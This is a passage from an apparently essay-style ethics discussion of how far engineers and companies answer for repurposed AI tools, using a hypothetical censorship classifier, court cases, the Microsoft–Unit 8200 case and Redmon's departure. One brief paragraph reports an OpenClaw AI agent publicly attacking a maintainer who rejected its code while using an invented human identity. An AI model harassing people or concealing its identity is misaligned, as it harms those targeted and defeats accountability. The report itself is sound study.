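The courts have disagreed so far, partly because the two laws differ. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the San Francisco case concerned the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The Washington majority therefore didn't require hostile intent. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge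 thought this law also required malice.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, written on 20 November while the request was pending, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in the Washington case the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The court still considered it significant that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A government customer may therefore see an engineer as a danger because she retains influence over her classifier, even if she does so to prevent misuse.

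Anthropic's refusal kept its product out of two uses it rejected, and the company estimates that this cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It is much less certain that the refusal prevented those uses, because the department can buy from others. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026), a US senator, suggests that the department was using negotiations with other suppliers to press Anthropic to give up its restrictions. That is her inference, and the department has other reasons for wanting several suppliers.

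The dispute differs from the classifier case because Claude is a general model, the restrictions concerned possible future uses, and the department answers to courts and an elected Congress. But the disagreement about "any lawful use" also applies to the ministry. Warren objects that such a standard leaves room for gross violations of civil liberties. The ministry's list of forbidden opinions may be legal in its own country, and a contract that allowed any lawful use of the classifier would then allow the ministry's use.

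## Shared work, employers and the claim that someone else would have built it

Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms because the people who run the company chose to. Most engineers can't make that decision for their employer. Suppose the engineer in the classifier case is an employee who trains the model. One colleague collects examples of threats, another tests the model on slang, a third deals with customers, and their employer decides who gets the classifier. After the blogger's arrest, each of them can say that the others did more, and that someone else would have done the work if they had refused.

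### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to tell who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own contribution and excuses. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, because both approaches obscure what individuals did.

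The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues give a more exact account in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). They list the usual conditions for blame (causal contribution, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing) and add that the person must be capable of acting responsibly. A problem of many hands arises when a group is responsible for a harm but none of its members is.

Suppose the colleague who deals with customers knows that the ministry jails its critics, but believes the classifier can recognise only threats. The engineer knows that it can recognise any opinion, but believes the customer is a transport authority. Anyone who knew both facts would have been alarmed, but no single employee knew both, even though the company did. If neither employee was careless, there is a real gap in responsibility, because the company should have seen the danger but nobody on the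 team is to blame for the sale.

Suppose instead that a manager knew both facts, approved the sale and deleted his emails. Outsiders may be just as unable to name a culprit, but an investigator with a backup of the emails could identify him. In the first version, no evidence could identify a culprit because nobody was guilty.

Real gaps in responsibility are probably rarer than they look, because somebody usually arranged the work. If the managers kept sales and engineering apart and gave nobody the job of comparing what they knew, they may be to blame for that arrangement even if they had never heard of the ministry.

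Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They drew 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a software project's maintainer, who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

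Nguyen and colleagues' claim is only that no effort can succeed while the arrangement lasts, and people can change the arrangement. OpenClaw could, for instance, require each agent to carry its operator's name.

The classifier case leaves no gap in responsibility for the censorship itself, because the ministry chose it. But accountability in their sense also requires a body that can question the ministry and impose consequences, and the ministry's country may have no such body. The blogger's lawyers may then pursue the supplier because it is the only party they can reach. That choice is understandable, but it is not evidence that the supplier did wrong.

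### Where engineers think their job ends

Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained pieces that other people can use without knowing how they work. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers to learn how this practice affects their sense of responsibility. The engineers came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents, and all but one were men.

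The interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but usually thought preventing it was somebody else's job. A researcher who had found a general way to improve models saw no particular danger in it, since it would work on any model. One interviewee compared his work to making pipe-making equipment for a customer who then turns the pipes into gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components expected whoever deployed the service to deal with biased translations. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the final users, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them.

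Each person therefore passed responsibility to someone closer to the customer, and no one accepted it. An engineer who trains a classifier could reason in the same way, and so could the colleague who writes its documentation. If everyone did, the only person left to ask about the ministry would be a salesman who earns a commission on the sale.

Some interviewees knew less than they wanted to about their teams' contracts or the uses of their software. One learned from a company announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts for ethical reasons. He agreed with the decision but wished he had been able to take part in it. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose. An interviewee who knew all his current clients expected to lose track of them once the number grew to 10,000.

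The twenty-seven interviews show how a real gap can develop when decent people each sensibly concentrate on one part of the work, but they can't show how common these attitudes are.

Companies often try to close such gaps with ethics checklists. Widder and Nafus object that the checklists assume an engineer can see and control the whole system. Their interviewees often saw filling them in as low-status work, and some teams passed it to contractors. The interviewees also found some problems easier to fit into a module than others. One researcher who worked on military AI worried about statistical bias in the weapons but much less about who his customers would aim them at. Similarly, a team that tested the classifier for bias against dialects could feel it had dealt with ethics without discussing the ministry.

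Engineers can influence later use without controlling it. One team removed the parts of its software that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. Anyone with enough skill could still train a recognition model, but they would have to do that work themselves. The classifier team could do something similar by leaving out a tool that sorts flagged posts by author, which a forum moderator would need only occasionally but the police would need every day.

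### Responsibility between companies

When the work passes between companies, each knows even less about the others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers know a model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, while users know what they want from it but may not know its weaknesses. The firms that adapt the model in between are often smaller and less expert. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no single firm could have found them.

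Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the system's user primarily responsible. They are writing about regulated firms, such as banks, whose AI does something the firm never wanted, whereas the classifier does what its user wants. Their criteria still apply to the suppliers. A contractor who connects the classifier to the national social networks knows the customer and the target, and could stop the project by refusing. The engineer who trained the model has contributed more of the technology but may not know who the customer or the target is.

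It is also difficult to trace who supplied what. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that companies often train one model on the output of another, and that different sources can produce the same output. If the ministry used the engineer's classifier to label a million posts and trained a smaller model on the labels, an investigator might find no trace of her weights in the smaller model.

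Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used software to extract relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Starting with 36 major model providers, they recorded who supplies, finances, owns or works with whom. A journalist could use the resulting map to find a classifier company's customers and investors. It would be less useful for finding a secret contract, because Cen and colleagues rely on press releases, news and company blogs, which they acknowledge omit private deals. The map also covers only organisations, so it can narrow a search to a company but can't identify individuals, such as a manager whose emails were deleted.

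### Contributors to a deepfake tool

Volunteers have no employer to blame. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 11 people involved with an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had publicly said it was for ethical uses only. A 2019 study they cite found that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

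The interviewees gave three main reasons why they thought they could do little about misuse. The first was the licence, which lets anyone use the program for any purpose. The leaders described the licence as an external constraint, although they had chosen it themselves.

They also called the program a tool. One said that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and several compared the program to Photoshop. Deepfakes, unlike paintings, are mostly abusive, which weakens these comparisons. The 96 per cent figure covers deepfakes in general, so this project's users may have behaved better, but its contributors knew what the technology was mostly used for.

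Finally, they thought the technology was inevitable. One leader, discussing the program's likely use in an attempt to influence an election, said that the people responsible would otherwise have used another app, and that deepfakes would have come about without him. Some contributors applied the same reasoning to safeguards, arguing that if they built in a filter against pornography, somebody would copy the code, remove the filter and attract users to a version whose community had no ethical rules.

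Their own conduct suggests that they had more influence than this. They banned people who asked for help with pornography, and users said that the leaders were doing all they could. One interviewee thought that technical restrictions would stop many people, because those who want such videos usually have little interest in how the program works. The leaders also responded to outside pressure, strengthening their public stance after Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub, which hosts the code, put it behind a login page.

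A project leader also said that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses. He tried not to read those details but used the reports to improve the program, and he conceded that one could argue for banning those users. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim that contributors can't know about misuse or do anything about it. An engineer who fixed the ministry's bugs while avoiding the text of its policies would be in much the same position.

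### Professional codes and "The Rules"

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. Clause 1.2 requires members to avoid harm and says that people can cause it while doing work their employer assigned. Those responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible. Members must also report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", although the clause adds that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

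Under Clause 2.5, a system's makers should evaluate its impacts thoroughly and take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict the system's risks, they should reassess those risks frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. Reassessment is difficult for anyone who publishes a model's weights, because she can't observe most of the model's use. She can at least keep testing her own copy against new kinds of misuse that others report.

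The ACM's code makes clear that an employee's duties extend beyond obedience, but it has little force. The ACM can expel a member who violates it, but an engineer can have a long career without ever joining.

*Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, a shorter document usually called "The Rules", deals directly with shared work. A committee led by the computer ethicist Keith Miller began circulating it in 2010. Under the first rule, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with one another and with anyone who knowingly uses the artefact as part of a larger system. The committee adds that sharing is "not a zero-sum game", so a person's responsibility doesn't shrink simply because more people become involved.

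Blomberg defends the same rejection of the pie model in the case of Stringer and Omar. But The Rules hold each person answerable only for effects that person could reasonably foresee, so the engineer and her colleague in sales may still differ in what they must answer for. Another rule does more to reduce this difference, because it requires a reasonable effort to take account of the social and technical system around the artefact. An engineer who makes that effort will ask who the customer is and discover that it is not a transport authority.

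Daniel Trusilo and David Danks apply a similar standard to civilian AI in armed conflict. They argue that AI multiplies the effects of many other technologies, so older accounts of dual use don't necessarily fit it. They hold everyone involved in building and running a system morally responsible for its reasonably foreseeable uses, whatever those people intended. They consider it foreseeable that armed forces will use civilian AI, including for support tasks, and that this will affect how the law of armed conflict applies. They also consider it foreseeable that such systems will appear in conflicts short of war.

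Such general foresight calls for general precautions, and Trusilo and Danks recommend three that may reduce an engineer's responsibility:

- testing what the system can do from several perspectives, including those of people who would use it in a conflict;
- embedding a digital watermark in the model's weights;
- monitoring for conflict-related uses and reporting them.

If a ministry employee leaked a copy of the software, the engineer could use the watermark to show whether it contained her model. Without a leak, she would have to ask the ministry for its files.

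### When the employer decides

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer. The survey asked about feelings, so it can't show how many of these projects did harm.

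In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found that software engineers' precarious personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives limited what they could do about their concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve them. The study drew on 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents, including people at charities, contractors and companies outside the technology industry.

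Engineers may also underestimate their influence. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concluded that they had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. The two findings are compatible because an engineer may be unable to stop the sale but still decide whether the classifier stores the names of the people it flags.

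When her employer is deciding whether to release the classifier, the engineer's first duty is to tell the people in charge accurately what it can do. If only she knows that it detects political opinions as easily as threats, they can't consider that risk unless she reports it. She should do so in writing, partly so that nobody can later claim not to have known. A written report would also remove one source of real gaps in responsibility, because the company's knowledge would no longer be scattered.

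If her employer goes ahead anyway, her obligations depend on what she is asked to do next. Fixing a fault that affects every customer involves her far less than building a category for supporters of a banned party. She should refuse to build the category, even if she would lose a lot by refusing. If she is only asked to fix the fault, she can reasonably consider what refusing would achieve and what she would lose.

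The harm an engineer would suffer by refusing can excuse her for doing the work without justifying the work itself. Someone who would lose her residence permit along with her job deserves less blame for staying than a chief scientist with three other job offers. The sale is equally wrong in both cases, and an employer who makes refusal ruinous is responsible for that pressure as well as for the sale.

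Engineers can also resist more quietly. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees worked for a company that used computer vision to check the quality of factory products. A client asked it to track the movements of garment workers. In the client's videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. This spared her a confrontation, but her employer never had to decide whether to accept such clients, so it could take on another one.

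Objecting openly is easier in a group. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had 16 people from three corporate teams and one activist group play a card game about what could go wrong with various AI products. They then interviewed the players about their usual discussions. Differences in power and ideas about what was "in scope" affected which criticisms people felt able to make at work. The game seemed unlikely to change any product directly, but it could help people discover which colleagues shared their doubts.

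Such colleagues can sometimes change a company's decisions. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract for Project Maven, in which the US military used AI to analyse drone footage. The protesters kept their own work out of the project, but it was true that someone else would do it, as the military continued with other companies, including Palantir.

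### The replaceability argument

The claim that somebody else would have done it is usually a shortened form of this argument:

1. If the engineer had not built the classifier, someone else would have built an equally good one.
2. The ministry would have obtained that one just as soon and used it in the same way.
3. So her work made no difference to the blogger or to anyone else the ministry arrested.
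4. Contributing to a harm is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. Therefore she did nothing wrong.

The first two premises are predictions, and people tend to accept them too easily. A substitute may arrive later. If the ministry arrests 40 people a month based on the classifier's flags, and a rival product would have taken another six months, the engineer's work could account for up to 240 arrests. A substitute may also be worse at recognizing irony or too expensive for the ministry.

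It can also be likely, but not certain, that someone else will supply the tool. Suppose four other companies could supply the ministry, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. So if the engineer's company refuses, there is about a 24 per cent chance that the ministry gets nothing.

The deepfake contributors show how people can hold inconsistent views about their own importance. One said he developed the program to open up an "impenetrable area of computer science" to ordinary people. If he succeeded, he enabled people who otherwise couldn't have made deepfakes to make them, and presumably some did so for purposes other than satire.

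The inconsistency matters because replaceability reduces the benefits attributable to the engineer as well as the harms. If another company would have released an equally good classifier in the same month, that classifier would have caught the same threats. If the engineer dismisses the arrests as inevitable, she can't also count the prevented assaults as her achievement.

### Glover's and Parfit's objections

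The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines this way of thinking in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits then develop scruples, so on their next raid each takes one bean from every bowl, and no villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes. The villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm.

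This argument applies well to software that many people each improve a little. If each of 100 engineers makes the classifier slightly better at finding forbidden opinions, it may be impossible to trace any arrest to one of them, but their improvements together could send many people to prison. The argument doesn't refute an engineer's claim that a substitute would have done exactly the same work. In that case Glover, who takes consequences seriously, looks to side effects. A person who refuses may encourage others to refuse, and one who joins makes the work seem more acceptable.

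In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit attacks the fourth premise. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made the victim worse off, given what the other did, so the premise implies that neither did wrong, which Parfit regards as absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

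If two companies both supply the ministry with classifiers, Parfit's reply defeats the excuse that one supplier would have been enough. The reply is less decisive if the second company would have supplied a classifier but didn't. Both gunmen in Parfit's example fired, whereas the engineer's hypothetical replacement has done nothing, so there is no second act to combine with hers. A defender of the argument could accept Parfit's example and keep the premise for cases where someone else would have acted but didn't.

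If being replaceable removed responsibility, however, a burglar would wrong nobody by emptying a house that another burglar was certain to empty the following night. The engineer's classifier also remains a cause of the arrest by the test that Porter and colleagues use, because it was part of the set of conditions that actually produced the arrest. Her contribution is still her own, although her replaceability affects how much good a refusal would do, which bears on how much she should sacrifice to refuse.

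Sometimes a refusal would make things worse. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job developing them, and if he declines, it will go to a man with no such scruples and far more zeal. Williams didn't think this settled what George should do, because George's deepest commitments also matter. An engineer who accepts the ministry's project in order to restrain it has a serious reason, but that reason commits her to restraining the project rather than delivering everything on time, as the zealous candidate would have done.

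### Christiano's assessment of his own work

Paul Christiano led early research at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In January 2023 he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which responded to a criticism from some people concerned about AI safety. They believed that the method had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had brought dangerous systems closer.

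Christiano stood by his work from 2017 to 2020, arguing that researchers could hardly make progress on the harder problems of alignment before they had basic methods working. He also thought the work had done little to speed up AI. In his view, the method was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but by then it would be increasingly certain that others would have developed it. He added that holding it back might only have delayed progress, with more sudden advances once people realised what the models could do. He did not claim that all research on the method was beneficial.

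Critics disputed how close the substitute was. In the discussion that followed, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback and released two months earlier. He thought its success had drawn a great deal of investment into AI and intensified the race between companies. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. They disagreed about the first two premises of the replaceability argument, and neither could settle the question by observing what would have happened in 2022 without the method.

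Christiano has to explain why others would have caused the same harm anyway but not produced the same benefit. His answer depends on timing. If safety researchers develop a method while it has little commercial value, they can learn from it early, and companies would have found it without them by the time it makes money. To defend her classifier in the same way, the engineer would have to show that small forums needed it years before the market would have provided one, and that the ministry would not have used it during those years.

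## What is owed after the repurposing comes to light

Christiano defended research he had already done. An engineer who can defend her work just as well may still have to decide what to do when she reads in a newspaper that the blogger was arrested and spent a night in a cell. Suppose she took every reasonable care before publishing the classifier, so that she is not to blame and the blogger could not win a negligence claim against her. Bernard Williams, Tony Honoré and David Enoch each give a reason to think the arrest still concerns her more than it concerns other readers.

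### Responsibility without fault

In *Moral Luck* (1976), Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any witness would regret the death, but the driver regrets it as something he did, a feeling Williams called "agent-regret". Other people will try to console him by pointing out that he couldn't have prevented it, but Williams thought they would have some doubts about him if he accepted this too readily. Agent-regret often brings a wish to make amends, even when nothing the driver can offer would make up for the death.

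The engineer is further from the harm than the driver, because the ministry's decision came between her work and the arrest. She can still regret publishing the classifier in a way that a stranger can't. She needn't think she made a mistake, just as the driver needn't think he should have stayed at home.

In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), Honoré compared acting to placing a bet. People take the credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, so it is fair that they also answer for the results when things turn out badly. Honoré called this "outcome responsibility" and thought it fair only if people are generally capable of succeeding at what they attempt. In his view, the law needs a further reason, such as fault or an unusually dangerous activity, before making someone pay damages.

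The engineer can't take credit for the assaults her classifier prevents and also rely on Honoré's earlier work with Hart to disclaim the arrest. That work seems to clear her of responsibility because it attributes the arrest to the ministry's free choice, but preventing the assaults also depended on a forum moderator's equally free choice to install the classifier and call the police.

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), Enoch agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate but rejects the conclusions Williams drew from it. He distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. In his view, a person can make herself responsible, by an act of will, for things such as her child's behaviour, her country's conduct or the unforeseen consequences of her own acts. Promising is similar, since someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat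 acquires a duty she didn't have before. Enoch argues that people may sometimes have a moral duty to use this power. If that duty applied to the engineer, she would have to accept the blogger's arrest as partly hers to deal with, without confessing to a fault she didn't commit.

Philosophers still disagree about how far the power to take responsibility extends. One disputed question, according to Boll's *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* (2024), is whether people can intelligibly take responsibility for someone else's actions or for the results of AI.

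A sceptic could accept everything Williams wrote about the driver and still deny that the driver owes anybody anything. Grief can be fitting too, and it creates no obligations. A feeling can also be understandable but mistaken, like the guilt of a passenger who survives a crash that killed the others. Enoch's account raises a further doubt, because if the engineer must take on a duty to help the blogger, it would be simpler to say that she already has one.

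One can reply that what the driver does matters more than what he feels. The parents might find him cold if he felt little but stopped, called an ambulance and later told them exactly what had happened, but they would have a much more serious complaint if he wept and drove off. Enoch's extra step is useful too, because what the engineer owes is vague until she commits to something. For example, a lawyer preparing the blogger's appeal can plan around her testimony if she has promised to appear, but not if she only wishes the blogger well.

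The sceptic could reply that the driver must call an ambulance because the driver is on the spot and has a telephone, as a passing cyclist would also have to call one. We can test whether having contributed to the harm adds anything by comparing the engineer with an outside expert who understands the classifier's errors equally well. Either could write a report for the blogger's appeal in a weekend. It seems fair to ask the engineer first, and to expect her to give up more weekends than the expert. Honoré's argument explains why, since the engineer accepted the credit for publishing the classifier.

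If this judgement is right, a blameless engineer owes roughly the same kinds of help as any capable bystander, but she should act sooner and sacrifice more. This holds even if the ministry has wronged her too. Someone who sees no reason to ask her for help before others could still think she has a bystander's duties, which are considerable given her knowledge.

### What she can still do

Six duties could follow from this, and how the engineer parted with the classifier determines which of them she can fulfil.

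| | Published | Built to order | Sold with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | From victims, leaks and deleted posts | Also from the ministry and her project records | Also from support requests |
| Warn those affected | Yes, publicly | Yes, but the contract may require secrecy | Yes, but the contract may require secrecy |
| Stop updates | Only by publishing no new versions | Nothing to stop after delivery | Yes |
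| Change the design | Only in new versions | Only if the ministry lets her | Yes, if the ministry installs the change |
| Help detect misuse | Yes | Yes, if she kept a copy | Yes |
| Compensate | Seldom more than help in kind | From her fee | From her fee and subscriptions |

The engineer first has to find out whether the ministry is using her classifier, because the newspaper may have named the wrong software. If she published the classifier, she has no customer to ask, but volunteers abroad could save public posts as they appear and check a day later which ones the ministry has deleted. She could then run the same posts through her own copy with a guess at the ministry's policy. If her copy flags a recipe for "revolutionary" pancakes as a call to revolt, and the ministry deleted that recipe too, the ministry may well be using her classifier or a model trained on its output.

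The same comparison would help outsiders detect the misuse, and the engineer can publish the test so they can repeat it. The blogger's lawyers could use it to challenge the claim that a trained official had read his post.

A warning should tell people what the classifier can recognise, so that those who rely on irony know it may not protect them. A public list of phrases that the classifier misses would help dissidents only until the ministry read it, and would also help people who send threats. The engineer could instead give the list to defence lawyers and to groups that train journalists in digital security. A confidentiality clause is a weak reason to leave people in danger of prison, but she should first consider whether speaking would endanger any employees she has in the ministry's country.

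The installed classifier will keep running after the engineer stops updating it, although it will get worse as people invent new code words. She will also stop receiving the support questions from which she learned about the ministry's plans, so she should save her records first. If the classifier was also catching real threats, it will catch fewer of them. That loss might justify taking a few days to decide, but hardly supplying updates for another year.

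Instead of stopping, she could send an update that makes the tool accept only her own policy on threats. The ministry would soon notice and could reinstall the old version. An update that secretly overlooked political posts could protect people for a while, but if customers found out, they would have a reason everywhere to distrust updates, including the ones that fix security holes.

Compensation is the hardest duty to justify when the engineer is not at fault. A student who gave the classifier away has earned nothing from the ministry and could not support a country's prisoners. If the ministry paid the engineer, she could give the money to a legal defence fund because she doesn't want to profit from the persecution, even if she did nothing wrong. Giving expert evidence requires only her time. A careless or complicit engineer would owe much more, for the ordinary reason that she helped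 to cause a wrongful harm.

After an open release, the engineer can no longer cut off the ministry's supply or change the design it uses, and a permissive licence gives her no right to demand either. She can still fulfil her duties to investigate, warn, help with detection and give evidence. These don't stop the ministry, but they give other people information they can act on.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

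Microsoft could cut off a customer of Azure, its cloud platform, as a seller of updates can. An engineer gives up that kind of control when she publishes her work. Azure rents storage and computing to all kinds of customers and was not built as a safety tool.

In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms of service. The company admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit had reportedly used the system since 2022, recording millions of mobile calls a day, and intelligence sources said it had used the recordings to prepare air strikes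 (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, 2026).

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a further review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that there was evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry.

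The investigators never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't in such investigations. They worked from the company's own accounts, documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company couldn't obtain under its privacy commitments. The promise also protects a hospital that stores patient records on Azure, so Microsoft had a good reason to keep it. But a host that won't look at content has to watch other signs more closely, such as how much storage an intelligence unit orders and what help it requests.

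Lawfare describes the withdrawal as a private "kill switch" that can limit a state's surveillance. The withdrawal came 50 days after the Guardian's article. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the archive of recordings held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit seems to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions. Microsoft ended part of its own contribution, but there is no evidence that this ended the surveillance.

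Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to investigate all its relevant contracts with Israel. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings unchanged and confirmed that the company still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI. Microsoft also promised stricter checks before national-security contracts, reviews when circumstances change, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns about the use of its technology. These changes may help the company notice the next case sooner.

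It is unclear whether headquarters could have noticed this case sooner. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli branch was open enough about the ministry's use of its systems. The branch's head then left, which the final report doesn't mention. If the branch did withhold what it knew, Microsoft's first review may have failed partly because the reviewers lacked that information.

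The final report contains no offer of compensation to the people whose calls the unit recorded. In its human rights commitments, Microsoft promises to provide access to remedy where it may have caused or contributed to harm. The company would struggle to identify the victims without examining the recordings, but it could fund legal help for people who have other evidence that the unit recorded them.

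### Redmon's departure

Joseph Redmon had much less control over his work because he had published it. He created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an open-source program that quickly finds and names objects in images. It was a general detector, not a safety tool. In *YOLOv3* (2018), the paper that introduced the third version, he wrote that researchers have a responsibility to at least consider the harm their work might do and think of ways to mitigate it. In a footnote to a sarcastic remark about the military, he disclosed that the US Navy's Office of Naval Research and Google were funding him.

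In February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* quotes him as saying that he had loved the work but that the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". He was responding to a discussion of the impact statements that NeurIPS had just introduced. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), the computer scientist Roger Grosse argued that predicting AI's effects on society was so hard that specialists should do it. Redmon called this a "really bad argument".

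Redmon's departure ended his own work on YOLO but did not affect the copies people already had. Other developers soon released new versions, as the newsletter Import AI (2020) recounts. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, suggested that Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness instead. Redmon did draw attention to the problem by leaving, probably more than another impact statement would have. But he did little for people whom armies or police were already watching with his software. They would have gained more from advice on how to fool it, which he was unusually well qualified to give.

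Redmon has since returned to modelling images. He is one of the lead authors of *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which presents open models for analysing satellite images, and he worked on the cheaper version that *OlmoEarth v1.2* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Partner organisations use the models in areas such as mangrove conservation and food security. According to the software company Voxel51, the licence bars military use.

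The new models are also less suited to watching individuals. Herzog and colleagues trained them on images in which each pixel covers ten metres of ground, so an ordinary car is smaller than a pixel. They chose this scale because finer images brought no significant improvement. An army could still use the models to map terrain. Redmon's return suggests that a researcher who regrets one tool can continue in the same field by choosing different uses and terms, although the licence can't stop someone willing to break it.

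### What other people can do

Ball and Hackemann propose remedies that remain available when a tool's maker, like Redmon, can't withdraw it. They accept that nobody can completely remove the potential for misuse, and they address the research community as a whole. Honoré's argument gives that community a reason to take these remedies seriously, because if alignment researchers take credit for safer chatbots, they should also help to expose the censorship that their methods make easier.

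Ball and Hackemann first propose standard tests that reveal what a model suppresses. Many existing tests concentrate on one country or place models on a left-right scale. They want tests that cover political contexts worldwide, measure authoritarian leanings and keep up with events. Universities and civil-society groups could build these without a company's permission, and an engineer who had seen the ministry's list could contribute questions based on it. Such tests work on any chatbot that outsiders can use, but they wouldn't work directly on the ministry's classifier, because only officials can send it texts. Researchers would have to study deleted posts instead.

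Outside audits could go further, because an auditor with access to the ministry's system would find the list of opinions in minutes. Ball and Hackemann want companies to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They suggest that legislators could extend the EU AI Act, which already requires providers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. An engineer can help by keeping good records and answering the auditors' questions. But the ministry would refuse to admit auditors, and Ball and Hackemann concede that the debate has no answer yet for states that are themselves the malicious actors.

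Ball and Hackemann think that no single model can be neutral, so people need a choice of models, as they need a choice of newspapers. That choice would limit the damage when one model censors. Competition authorities can prevent monopolies, governments can fund alternatives, and an engineer can add to the choice by publishing her own model. The blogger would gain little from this remedy because, although he can switch to another chatbot, he can't choose which classifier the ministry runs on his posts.

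People also have to notice censorship before they switch. Ball and Hackemann recommend teaching users about it and cite evidence that even short training helps people recognise misinformation. It may be harder to teach them to notice what a chatbot has left out.

A candid impact statement is the only remedy the engineer can carry out alone. ICML, the conference that published Ball and Hackemann's paper, tells authors that a stock sentence is enough when the likely consequences of their work are well established. Ball and Hackemann object that this encourages superficial statements. ICML's organisers could stop accepting the stock sentence for papers on filters and classifiers.

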